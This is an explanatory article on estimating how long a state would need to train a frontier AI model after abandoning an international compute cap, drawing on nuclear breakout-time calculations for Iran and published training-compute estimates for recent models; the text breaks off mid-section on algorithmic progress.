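# How to estimate how long a state would need to train a frontier AI model from the chips it already has

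## What the estimate measures and the formula behind it

In research on international agreements to limit AI, breakout occurs when a state openly abandons a limit on AI training and rushes to train a model the limit forbade. Breakout time is the time from the decision to break out to the completion of a frontier model, meaning one about as capable as the best model existing on the date specified in the estimate. The term comes from nuclear arms control. For AI, the estimate depends largely on hardware, because developers train frontier models on specialized chips that are expensive, use a lot of electricity and remain in place after a government signs a treaty.

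No such limit exists at present. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification and are not arms control. Negotiators of a stronger agreement would have to ask how long each side could take to respond if the other left. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) addresses the related question of how much notice a state must give before withdrawing. Finke considers a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and is starting to build a data center. The signatories should have at least enough time to stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a frontier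 data center so far took around four months, so Finke recommends a notice period of four months.

The estimate also changes while an agreement lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. Two years in, it would need 5.74 months, because its stock of chips has kept growing while the leader's models have not improved. These figures rest on scenario assumptions and describe a secret advance, but the same mechanism applies to an open dash, since chips accumulated during an agreement shorten the time a state would need to train a frontier model.

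### Training and the chips that do it

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means finding good values for them. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts what comes next in a large collection of text and other data. After each batch of examples, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made those predictions better. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks.

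Post-training makes the model useful. Much of this stage is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as a math problem, a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how OpenAI used this technique to build step-by-step reasoning into its o1 model.

Both stages consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, so one can measure their size by counting these operations. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. Unless stated otherwise, training compute means the total FLOP used to train one model, including post-training but excluding experiments. The European Commission also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Chips usually multiply and add in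 a single instruction, which some software counts as one FLOP and chip makers count as two. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, uses the chip makers' convention. Mixing the two conventions makes an estimate wrong by a factor of two.

Accelerators, such as Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Huawei Ascends, are chips built to carry out a very large number of these operations at once. They are usually compared with the Nvidia H100, whose peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP per second on numbers stored in 16 bits, rounded here to 1e15 (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). H100-equivalents count chips by peak speed, so a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half of one. Even at peak speed, a single H100 would need almost 16,000 years for a training run of 5e26 FLOP. Developers therefore build clusters, in which a fast network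 joins many thousands of accelerators to work on one run.

### A cap on training compute

A cap on training compute forbids anyone from training a model with more than a stated number of floating-point operations (FLOP). It is an indirect way to limit what AI systems can do. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would rather limit capabilities themselves, but they note that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. A developer does know the number of operations in advance, and an inspector can check it.

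The draft treaty would ban any training run above 1e24 FLOP, about a third of the 3e24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. The limit for further training of models that predate the agreement would be 1e23 FLOP, because by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 1e24 FLOP, and the parameters of many were public. Runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

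The treaty would also require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Within 120 days, each state would hand over a register of these clusters with their locations, chip types and quantities. The register would make breakout time easier to estimate because it would supply the number of chips, which outsiders otherwise have to piece together.

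The treaty would leave existing chips in place to run permitted models. Scher and colleagues address the objection that this makes breakout time too short. They write that if states instead decommissioned the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They are optimistic that verification, backed by the will to enforce, would suffice without going so far. Whether that optimism is justified depends a good deal on how long a state would need to train a frontier model using those chips.

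### Where the clock starts and stops

Writers define breakout differently. For Scher and colleagues, it is an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, measures the time a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted capabilities to gravely dangerous ones, and recommends that a pause keep this time to at least two to three years. Dangerous capabilities are arguably what everyone cares about, but nobody knows how much more computation they would take than today's models, so the time needed to reach them can't be calculated from a stock of chips. A less ambitious target is a model about as capable as the best existing one. Developers have already trained a model at that level, so the compute required can at least be estimated.

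The estimate counts time from the state's decision to break out. Other governments can begin to act only when they notice, but the estimate excludes that delay because it depends on their intelligence services and has no fixed relation to chips. They can subtract the delay to find how long they would have to act. In an open breakout the delay may be short, though a government could well decide some weeks before it announces anything.

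Breakout time ends when the model has completed post-training. Using the model in an economy or an army takes more time and more chips, so breakout time is shorter than the time until the breakout has practical effects.

Three kinds of work take place between those two points. Assembly time is the time needed to power and connect the chips and, where necessary, house or move them. Preparation time is the time needed to get data, software, experiments and staff ready before the main training run. Run time is the length of that run. Assembly and preparation can overlap, since engineers can clean data while electricians lay cable, so breakout time is usually less than the sum of the three. Working out the overlap is a separate step.

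### The core formula

Only run time has a formula:

run time = training compute ÷ (chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)

The product in brackets is the useful work the cluster does each second. Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training computation during a run. It is always well below 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI puts it at around 30 to 50 percent for large distributed runs. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues rearrange the same relation to estimate a model's training compute, multiplying training time, number of chips, peak speed and utilization.

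A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents at 35 percent utilization does 100,000 × 1e15 × 0.35 = 3.5e19 useful FLOP per second. If the training run needs 5e26 FLOP, a placeholder until the target is chosen, it would take 5e26 / 3.5e19, or about 14.3 million seconds, which is 165 days. The run would take 193 days at 30 percent utilization and 116 days at 50 percent, so the ordinary range of utilization changes the estimate by about two and a half months.

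The same division shows how the thresholds in the draft treaty relate to each other. Scher and colleagues assume that 16 H100s train at 50 percent utilization on 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones. At that rate, the cluster needs 7.3 days to reach 1e22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 1e24, where the ban begins. An owner of unregistered chips could thus reach the monitoring threshold but would struggle to reach the ban. On the assumptions of the 165-day example, a frontier run on 16 H100s would take some 2,800 years. The cluster of 100,000 would pass the ban threshold in about eight hours. A dash therefore depends on the large clusters, which are also the ones that other states are most likely to know about.

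For a state with a million chips, the formula gives 16.5 days. That figure covers only the training run, not the time before it starts. As an illustration, if assembly and preparation together took 120 days regardless of the number of chips, the state would need about 137 days to produce a frontier model.

| H100-equivalents | Run time (days) | Breakout time if the run starts on day 120 | Run time as share of the total |
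|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 165 | 285 | 58% |
| 300,000 | 55 | 175 | 31% |
| 1,000,000 | 17 | 137 | 12% |
| 3,000,000 | 6 | 126 | 4% |

Having ten times as many chips shortens the training run by 90% but the breakout time by only about half. Tripling the stock again, from one million to three million, saves 11 days, while a one-month delay in connecting the chips adds 30 days in every row. Chip count and utilization are therefore the most important inputs when the stock is small. They hardly matter when it is large, because the estimate then depends on how quickly the state can get the chips powered, connected and ready.

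The 120 days are an assumption rather than an estimate. They match the four months that Finke gives for the fastest data center construction to date, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build takes 12 months. But those figures are for new buildings. A state whose chips are already in one large, well-connected site could skip most of that work, so the 17 days would make up a larger share of its total time. A state with a million chips spread over hundreds of sites might need longer than 120 days. The table also assumes that connecting a million chips takes no longer than connecting 100,000, which seems unlikely.

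The fastest dash therefore does not always use every chip. In the table, going from 300,000 chips to a million shortens the run by 39 days. If the bigger cluster takes more than 39 days longer to get ready, the state finishes sooner with the smaller one.

The 17-day figure has a second, smaller problem. The formula assumes that ten times as many chips finish training in a tenth of the time, but training is partly sequential because each update to the parameters builds on the one before. Developers can keep more chips busy by processing more data per update, but Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* explains that beyond a "critical batch size" the extra data brings diminishing returns, which limits how much training fits into a given period. A run on a million chips would probably take longer than the formula predicts. Even if it took twice as long, the illustrative breakout time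 would rise only from 137 days to 153.

### The order of the choices

An estimator starts with the target model, because it determines the training compute, which is needed to judge whether a chip stock is large or small. The next step is to count all accelerators within the state's reach, installed or stored, and convert them to H100-equivalents. The estimator then discounts this chip stock for the utilization the state could achieve, the number of chips a network could join into one run, and the number the available electricity could supply. The result is the usable stock, and the formula uses all of it or whatever part the state chooses to wait for. The estimator sets the assembly time for that number of chips and the preparation time that runs alongside it, then adds the run time. Finally, the estimator changes the assumptions one at a time to see which ones the answer depends on.

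## How nuclear breakout time is calculated and what carries over to AI

Like the formula for run time, the nuclear estimate divides the work required by the rate at which machines do it. Analysts have worked it out in most detail for Iran, because negotiators built the 2015 nuclear deal around a breakout time of one year. In the Iran debate, breakout time means the time the country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

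### Separative work

Natural uranium is 0.711 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb, and nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Power reactors typically use uranium with less than 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons use about 90 percent. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound, so fast that the lighter molecules containing uranium-235 partly separate from the heavier ones. Operators link many centrifuges into cascades to reach high concentrations.

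Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, treat the machinery as a black box with one stream going in and two coming out. The feed has mass F and uranium-235 share x_f, the product P and x_p, and the waste, or tails, W and x_w. No uranium disappears on the way, which gives the mass balance:

F = P + W

F·x_f = P·x_p + W·x_w

It follows that each kilogram of product needs (x_p − x_w) ÷ (x_f − x_w) kilograms of feed. The mass balance gives the amounts but not the effort of separating them. For that, physicists use a value function:

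V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. Separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

separative work = P·V(x_p) + W·V(x_w) − F·V(x_f)

With masses in kilograms, the result is in separative work units, or SWU. The value function makes a centrifuge's output the same whatever the concentration of its feed, so analysts can add up the output of thousands of machines.

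Making 25 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium, with tails at 0.3 percent, takes 5,456 kg of feed and leaves 5,431 kg of tails. The value function per kilogram is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the enrichment takes about 4,820 separative work units (SWU). The 2015 deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest and least capable type. At 0.9 SWU a year each, they do 4,554 SWU a year and would need 12.7 months.

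The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses a slightly larger amount as its benchmark for one bomb. Its "significant quantity" is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Barzashka and Oelrich calculate that producing this much would take 5,360 SWU, or 14 months with the same machines. Writers often say "25 kg" without specifying whether they mean the uranium-235 alone or the total enriched uranium.

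### The head start from enriched material

A state that already has enriched uranium has done part of the enrichment work. The table shows the results of the same formula for four starting materials, again for producing 25 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium with 0.3 percent tails.

| Starting material | Uranium feed (kg) | Work (SWU) | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 5,456 | 4,820 | 12.7 months |
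| 3.67% | 665 | 1,725 | 4.5 months |
| 20% | 114 | 462 | 37 days |
| 60% | 38 | 113 | 9 days |

Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent, the highest level the deal allowed, takes almost two thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade. By 60 percent enrichment, about 98 percent of the work is done. The early steps take the most work because the centrifuges have to process tonnes of material to remove the uranium-238. By the later steps, only a few dozen kilograms are left.

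Breakout time also depends on the tails assay, the concentration of uranium-235 in the waste. A state in a hurry can accept a higher tails assay, which saves work but uses more feed. Starting from uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, raising the tails assay from 0.3 to 1 percent cuts the work from 1,725 to about 1,160 SWU and increases the feed from 665 to 833 kg. A large stock of low-enriched uranium therefore shortens a breakout partly because it lets the state use more feed to save work.

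The deal capped Iran's stock at 300 kg of gas enriched to 3.67 percent. That contains about 203 kg of uranium, enough for less than 8 kg of weapons-grade material. If Iran used the whole stock and made the rest of the 25 kg from natural uranium, breakout time would fall from 12.7 months to about ten. For a full significant quantity, it would be just under 12 months. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains that negotiators could allow more stock but fewer centrifuges and leave breakout time unchanged.

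### How the estimates for Iran differed

In early July 2015, shortly before the nuclear deal, US intelligence put Iran's breakout time at two to three months, according to Graham Allison and Gary Samore in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*. That estimate must assume Iran would start from its stock of low-enriched uranium. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* calculates that the roughly 9,000 centrifuges then running would have needed 1.6 months starting from low-enriched uranium, but 6.8 months from natural uranium.

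The US government expected the deal to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years. Jon Wolfsthal, then an official at the National Security Council, later explained that the year was meant to leave time for an international response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Olli Heinonen, formerly the IAEA's head of safeguards, and Simon Henderson checked the one-year figure in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* (2015). The political scientist Alan Kuperman thought the figure badly misleading and set out his own calculation in the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*.

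| Estimate for the deal's limits | SWU per IR-1 a year | Weapons-grade uranium per bomb | Additional feed or machines | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 0.9–1.0 | about 27 kg | none | 12 months |
| Wisconsin Project | 0.79 | 16 kg, plus processing losses | none | 12 months |
| Heinonen and Henderson | 1.3 | about 27 kg | none | 7–8 months |
| Kuperman | as US government | 13 kg | some near-20% uranium; 1,000 newer centrifuges | 3 months |

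The Wisconsin Project's estimate of breakout time agrees with the US government's only because two differences in their assumptions cancel out. The Wisconsin Project assumes slower centrifuges, which lengthen the breakout, and a bomb that needs less uranium, which shortens it. With the same centrifuge output but the IAEA's significant quantity of uranium, its estimate would be 16 months.

Heinonen and Henderson focus on the output of the IR-1 centrifuge. The United States used a figure of 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, while Iran used 0.66. But in 2014 the head of Iran's atomic energy organization said the machines yielded "less than 2". He was apparently counting by the mass of the gas, and the figure would be about 1.3 by the mass of the uranium. Producing 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium would take 17 months at 0.66 SWU and about nine months at 1.3. If Iran also used the permitted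 300 kg of low-enriched gas, the higher output would shorten the time to the seven or eight months that Heinonen and Henderson report.

Kuperman changed three assumptions. He cited a Natural Resources Defense Council study in which a low-skill bomb-maker needs 13 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which halves the work and cuts the time from 12 months to six. Turning a sixth of Iran's near-20-percent uranium back into gas would cut the time by another third, to four months. Finally, Iran could reinstall 1,000 of its second-generation IR-2m centrifuges in the first two months and nearly double its capacity, which would cut the total to three months. The arithmetic of this last step, at least, is sound. Heinonen and Henderson put the IR-2m at 3 to 5 SWU a year, so 1,000 of them would add 3,000 to 5,000 SWU a year to the permitted machines' 4,554. With twice the capacity, the last two months of work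 would take one.

Allison and Samore disputed all three changes. They argued that a first bomb would need more material than one made by experts, and that Iran would have to dilute its enriched uranium or ship it abroad. They also said the spare centrifuges would be in a warehouse under constant surveillance and would take weeks or months to reassemble. Like Kuperman, Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* says Iran would use its spare machines, but it says that installing, balancing and spinning thousands of them takes considerable time. The final text of the deal, published eight days after Kuperman's post, counted other chemical forms of uranium towards the 300 kg cap, which partly answered his point about feed. The amount of uranium needed per bomb remained a matter of judgment, because it depends on the skill of Iran's weapon designers and what explosive yield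 they would accept.

The one-year breakout time was also expected to be temporary. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), a research group led by the former inspector David Albright, first estimated that it would fall to six months by the deal's thirteenth year. The institute lowered that estimate to four months after seeing Iran's plan for adding centrifuges.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually exceeded its limits. Albright and Burkhard's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* gives the institute's estimate for late February 2020 as 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. A State Department official put breakout time at as little as one week in March 2022, and the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week" in May 2025. Those figures fit the table above. With 60 percent material, even the 5,060 old centrifuges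 would need only nine days, and Iran had by then installed more and better ones. At that point the old disputes hardly affected the total, since halving the amount per bomb would save only a few days.

All these figures leave out the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon. When the negotiations ended, US intelligence thought this would take Iran about a year and could proceed alongside enrichment, so the whole process would also take about a year. In April 2022 a State Department official still estimated that weaponization would take about a year. The estimated time for enrichment had fallen from a year to a week, but the estimate for a finished weapon had barely changed. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2023 that a weapon would take "several months", without explaining his assumptions.

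### After the strikes of June 2025

Israeli and American strikes in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Since then, the reported US estimates have covered the time needed to build a whole weapon. A May 2026 Reuters report, carried by the Miami Herald as *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, puts that time at three to six months before the strikes and about nine months to a year after them. A second war, which began in February 2026, did not change the estimate, partly because American attacks concentrated on conventional forces. The difference between these estimates and the earlier "less than one week" does not show how much the strikes lengthened enrichment, because the earlier figure covered enrichment alone.

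By November 2026, the basic inputs for calculating Iran's breakout time were missing. Inspectors could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or the location of 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

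If Iran could recover the 60 percent material, it would need only a small plant to enrich it for a bomb. Under the table's assumptions, 500 IR-1s, a tenth of the number the deal allowed, could enrich enough for one bomb in about three months. But the Arms Control Association found no evidence that Iran was trying to dig up the material before the February strikes. An estimate made now therefore depends mostly on guesses about what Iran can recover and where it could enrich it, and a more precise SWU calculation would not improve those guesses.

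### From centrifuges to chips

A centrifuge corresponds to a chip, and its annual output in SWU corresponds to the useful FLOP a chip delivers per second. The SWU needed for a bomb correspond to the compute needed to train the target model. The dispute over the IR-1 centrifuge's output is about utilization. Iran's atomic energy chief put its nominal output at over 3 SWU by gas mass, against less than 2 in practice. Heinonen and Henderson therefore wanted the nuclear deal to limit Iran's total capacity to 5,000 SWU a year, rather than limit only the number of machines. Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents for the same reason, but they still have to estimate utilization.

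The time needed to reinstall stored centrifuges corresponds to assembly time. Centrifuges and AI chips also both have large civilian uses. The Wisconsin Project calculates that fueling Iran's one power reactor would take about 100,000 SWU a year, enough for roughly 25 bombs. Similarly, a state could collect far more chips to run permitted models than it would need to train a forbidden one.

The comparison is weaker for the amount of work required. Once the estimator has fixed the mass, the concentrations and the tails, physics determines the SWU. Iran can't lower that number through research, although better weapon designers need less uranium to begin with. The FLOP needed for a model of a given ability fall as developers improve their methods, so an AI estimate needs a date as well as a target. Allison and Samore's objection that no state would break out for a single bomb doesn't apply to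 AI, because a state can copy a finished model as often as it likes.

Centrifuges are also easier to combine than chips. Two plants can each produce half of the uranium for a bomb without exchanging anything. The chips in a training run have to keep exchanging updates, so two clusters can't each train half a model and put the halves together at the end. A count of centrifuges is therefore closer to a measure of usable capacity than a count of chips is.

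A state's existing models correspond to its stock of enriched uranium. Suppose the target needs 5e26 FLOP and the state can continue training, without loss, a model already trained with 4e26. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents at 35 percent utilization would then need 33 days instead of 165. A state that already held the weights (the stored parameters) of a frontier model would need no training run to match it, just as a state with 90 percent enriched uranium needs no centrifuges. Between those cases, the saving is hard to calculate. The value function gives the exact amount of work that a kilogram of 20 percent enriched uranium saves, but nothing comparable exists for a less capable model. A state can also pool small lots of uranium, but it can't combine a thousand models trained with 1e24 FLOP each into the equivalent of one trained with 1e27. Inspectors can weigh uranium and have it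 shipped abroad, but if they watch a state delete a model, they can't be sure that it was the only copy.

Know-how also gives a state a head start, and Iran's case suggests that it outlasts limits on equipment. State Department officials expected that returning to the deal would leave Iran with a breakout time of less than a year, because Iran had learned to operate more advanced centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Recent Irreversible Nuclear Advances* reaches much the same conclusion. Engineers who have trained frontier models would likewise still know how to do it after their government signed a cap. But a state can lose know-how, and Albright thinks Israel's killing of Iranian scientists has made it less certain that Iran could build a working bomb.

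### A breakout time of two to three years

The LessWrong proposal for a breakout time of at least two to three years takes the Iran deal as its precedent. It defines dangerous AI as AI that can improve itself without human help or can enable attacks with biological weapons. It would keep the most capable permitted model far enough below that level for others to catch a violator in time. As in the Iran deal, negotiators could trade one limit for another, allowing a stronger model in exchange for fewer chips.

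The central argument is that AI progress speeds itself up because researchers use current models to build the next ones. Going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to dangerous capabilities should therefore take less time than going from 60 to 80 percent. The author contrasts this with uranium, where having half the material for a bomb does not speed up production of the other half. That is true of quantity, but when uranium is enriched to higher concentrations, the last stretch is also by far the shortest. The more important difference is that the length of that stretch can be calculated in advance from the value function, while nobody can say how much a given AI model would speed up work on its successor.

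The author asks for a breakout time of two to three years partly because of this uncertainty. If an estimate of three years were too long by a factor of three, the real time would still be one year. The author considers that enough for slow institutions to react, but admits the figure is somewhat arbitrary. The author also believes that fully self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace. A pause that only froze today's models might therefore leave too little time, so the author suggests destroying the weights of some of the strongest, including GPT-6.

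The proposal does not calculate any figure from chip counts. Its example of the trade between models and chips uses an unspecified number N, and the two to three years are a goal for negotiators. The feedback it describes matters less when a state only has to match the best existing model, although AI assistance could still shorten the preparation or reduce the compute needed.

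## Choosing the model to be trained and its compute

The compute a state needs depends on which model it wants to train, whereas physics fixes the work needed to enrich uranium for a bomb. A state that breaks out might want to reproduce a model from a few years ago, match the best one available today or train something better. The estimator has to choose a target model and then estimate its compute, often from incomplete information.

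Reproducing an old model takes little time. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the OpenAI model that led the field in March 2023, took around 2e25 FLOP. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest data center in December 2025 could do more than 20 such runs a month, or about one every day and a half. But much better models are already in wide use, so few governments would worry about another GPT-4.

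Whether to estimate the time to match today's best model or to exceed it depends on which state is breaking out. A cap on training leaves existing models in place, so a state whose companies already run the best ones would gain little from training another of the same quality. It would break out to get a better one. A state whose developers are behind might be satisfied with catching up. The two states' breakout times therefore aren't directly comparable, even if they have the same number of chips.

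### How to estimate training compute

If a developer publishes the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it, an estimator can count the operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short word or part of one. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the six comes from. For each token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which is two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more FLOP per parameter.

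Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, according to a commenter on Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026). Its training compute of 3e24 FLOP therefore implies about 13.5 trillion tokens. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would overstate the training compute by a factor of 18.

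The other common method is to rearrange the formula for run time and calculate compute from the hardware used. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model whose largest version took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 to train. The V100 is an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 1.25e14 FLOP per second, so at an assumed 30 percent utilization, the total is 8.1e21 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilization.

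When developers disclose neither the model's size nor the hardware, Epoch AI can still estimate compute from benchmark scores. It plots the scores of models with known compute, fits a curve and reads off the compute that usually corresponds to the new model's score. A developer with unusually good methods will have used less compute than the curve suggests. This matters less for a breakout estimate, which is based on the compute typically needed to reach a given level of ability.

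Epoch AI gives each estimate of training compute a 90 percent confidence range of a factor of three, ten or 31 in either direction. GPT-4's estimate has the widest range because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Even with a factor of three, the true figure behind an estimate of 5e26 could be anywhere between 1.7e26 and 1.5e27. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that needs 165 days for 5e26 would then need between 55 and 496 days. That spread is much wider than the one produced by the ordinary range of utilization.

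### Estimates for recent models

Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, had the largest training run on Epoch AI's list of key findings, at about 5e26 FLOP. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cites the same figure and asks whether anyone will reach 1e27 FLOP before June 2027.

Epoch AI also estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. At full speed, the chips would perform 8.9e26 FLOP in that time, so a total of 5e26 FLOP implies 56 percent utilization, somewhat above the usual range. At 35 percent, they would perform only 3.1e26 FLOP. The estimates of chip-hours and total FLOP both rest largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls vague, so the mismatch may only reflect their imprecision.

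The largest run also doesn't necessarily produce the best model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which would be under 6e25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more without clearly outperforming them. A skilled developer in 2025 might therefore have needed much less than 5e26 FLOP to reach the frontier.

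Estimates for 2026 models are less certain. The commenter on Greenblatt's essay considers roughly 1e27 FLOP a reasonable estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's "Spud", which the LifeArchitect page *GPT 6* identifies as GPT-5.5. The calculation starts with 300 megawatts of electricity, enough to power about 200,000 H100s, which would perform 1.3e27 FLOP in three months at 40 percent utilization.

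That calculation uses the chips' speed on 8-bit numbers, which is twice their 16-bit speed. With 16-bit numbers, they would do only about 6e26 FLOP in the same three months. Epoch AI's database does not adjust for this difference, so the estimator has to check that the target and the chip speed use the same number format.

The commenter also gets 1e27 FLOP by counting operations, assuming 1.2 trillion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter. But the commenter chose that parameter count as the size that would make good use of 1e27 FLOP, so the agreement is not independent evidence. Outsiders disagree widely about model sizes. In the same discussion, one estimates that GPT-5 has 300 to 900 billion total parameters, and another estimates about 2 trillion.

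### Working backwards from GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model's training run was the company's largest so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman would not discuss the model's size or architecture.

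William Fithian, a Berkeley statistics professor who co-wrote a proposal for a ten-year pause on training, told Nautilus that Astra took "probably four to six months" to train on more than 100,000 chips. Fithian doesn't work for OpenAI, so any calculation based on his figure relies on an outsider's claim.

The result also depends on the type of chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI used about 100,000 or more "Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). He must have meant GPUs, as the headline says, rather than server racks, as the article assumes. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would contain 7.2 million. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that about half that number would need ten gigawatts and match nearly all the AI chips then deployed.

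Each of these GPUs has a peak speed of about 2.5e15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, two and a half times that of an H100. With 150 days as the middle of Fithian's range and 35 percent utilization, the calculation is:

100,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.35 × 150 × 86,400 = 1.1e27 FLOP

If the chips had been H100s, the estimate would be 4.5e26. Varying the duration from four to six months and utilization from 30 to 50 percent gives a range of 0.8e27 to 1.9e27 around the central estimate. If OpenAI did all the work on 8-bit numbers, the central estimate would double to 2.3e27. OpenAI may also have used more than 100,000 chips or paused the run.

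Counting chip time instead of FLOP removes some of these uncertainties. On the same assumptions, training Astra took 900 million H100-equivalent hours, almost four times the estimate for Grok 4. A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents and the same utilization would need 375 days to repeat the run.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2e25 | Secondhand reports on hardware and duration |
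| Grok 3 (February 2025) | over 1e26 | First model above this level in Epoch AI's data |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5e26 | Vague statements from xAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 (2026) | about 1e27 | A commenter's guess from the supply of chips |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | about 1.1e27 | Arithmetic on Fithian's claim |

### The growing share of reinforcement learning

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so an estimate that left out post-training was only about 1 percent too low. Then developers found ways to use much more reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training achieves what used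 to take $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data, and the reduction varies between benchmarks.

This probably explains how GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less compute. But a state couldn't assume it would save as much compute. Epoch AI believes OpenAI used a smaller model partly because applying these methods to a larger one would have required more experiments, or more training data of the right kind, than it had time for.

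Developers have since expanded reinforcement learning quickly. Epoch AI cites one estimate that its compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that started at 1 percent of pretraining compute would match pretraining after eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected this growth to slow within about a year and total training compute to start rising again.

A compute estimate that covers only pretraining can now be far too low. If a model receives 5e26 FLOP of pretraining and the same amount of reinforcement learning, it needs 1e27 FLOP in total, and the run takes at least twice as long as the pretraining figure suggests. The 6 × parameters × tokens formula underestimates the total whenever the token count covers only the pretraining data. The hardware method includes both stages if the reported duration does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's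 abilities to both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but Fithian's four to six months may cover only one of them, in which case 1.1e27 is too low.

### How better methods lower the target

Developers lower the compute needed for a given ability by improving the network's design, the training algorithm and the data. Published estimates of this algorithmic progress range from about threefold to as much as 60-fold a year, largely because they measure different things.

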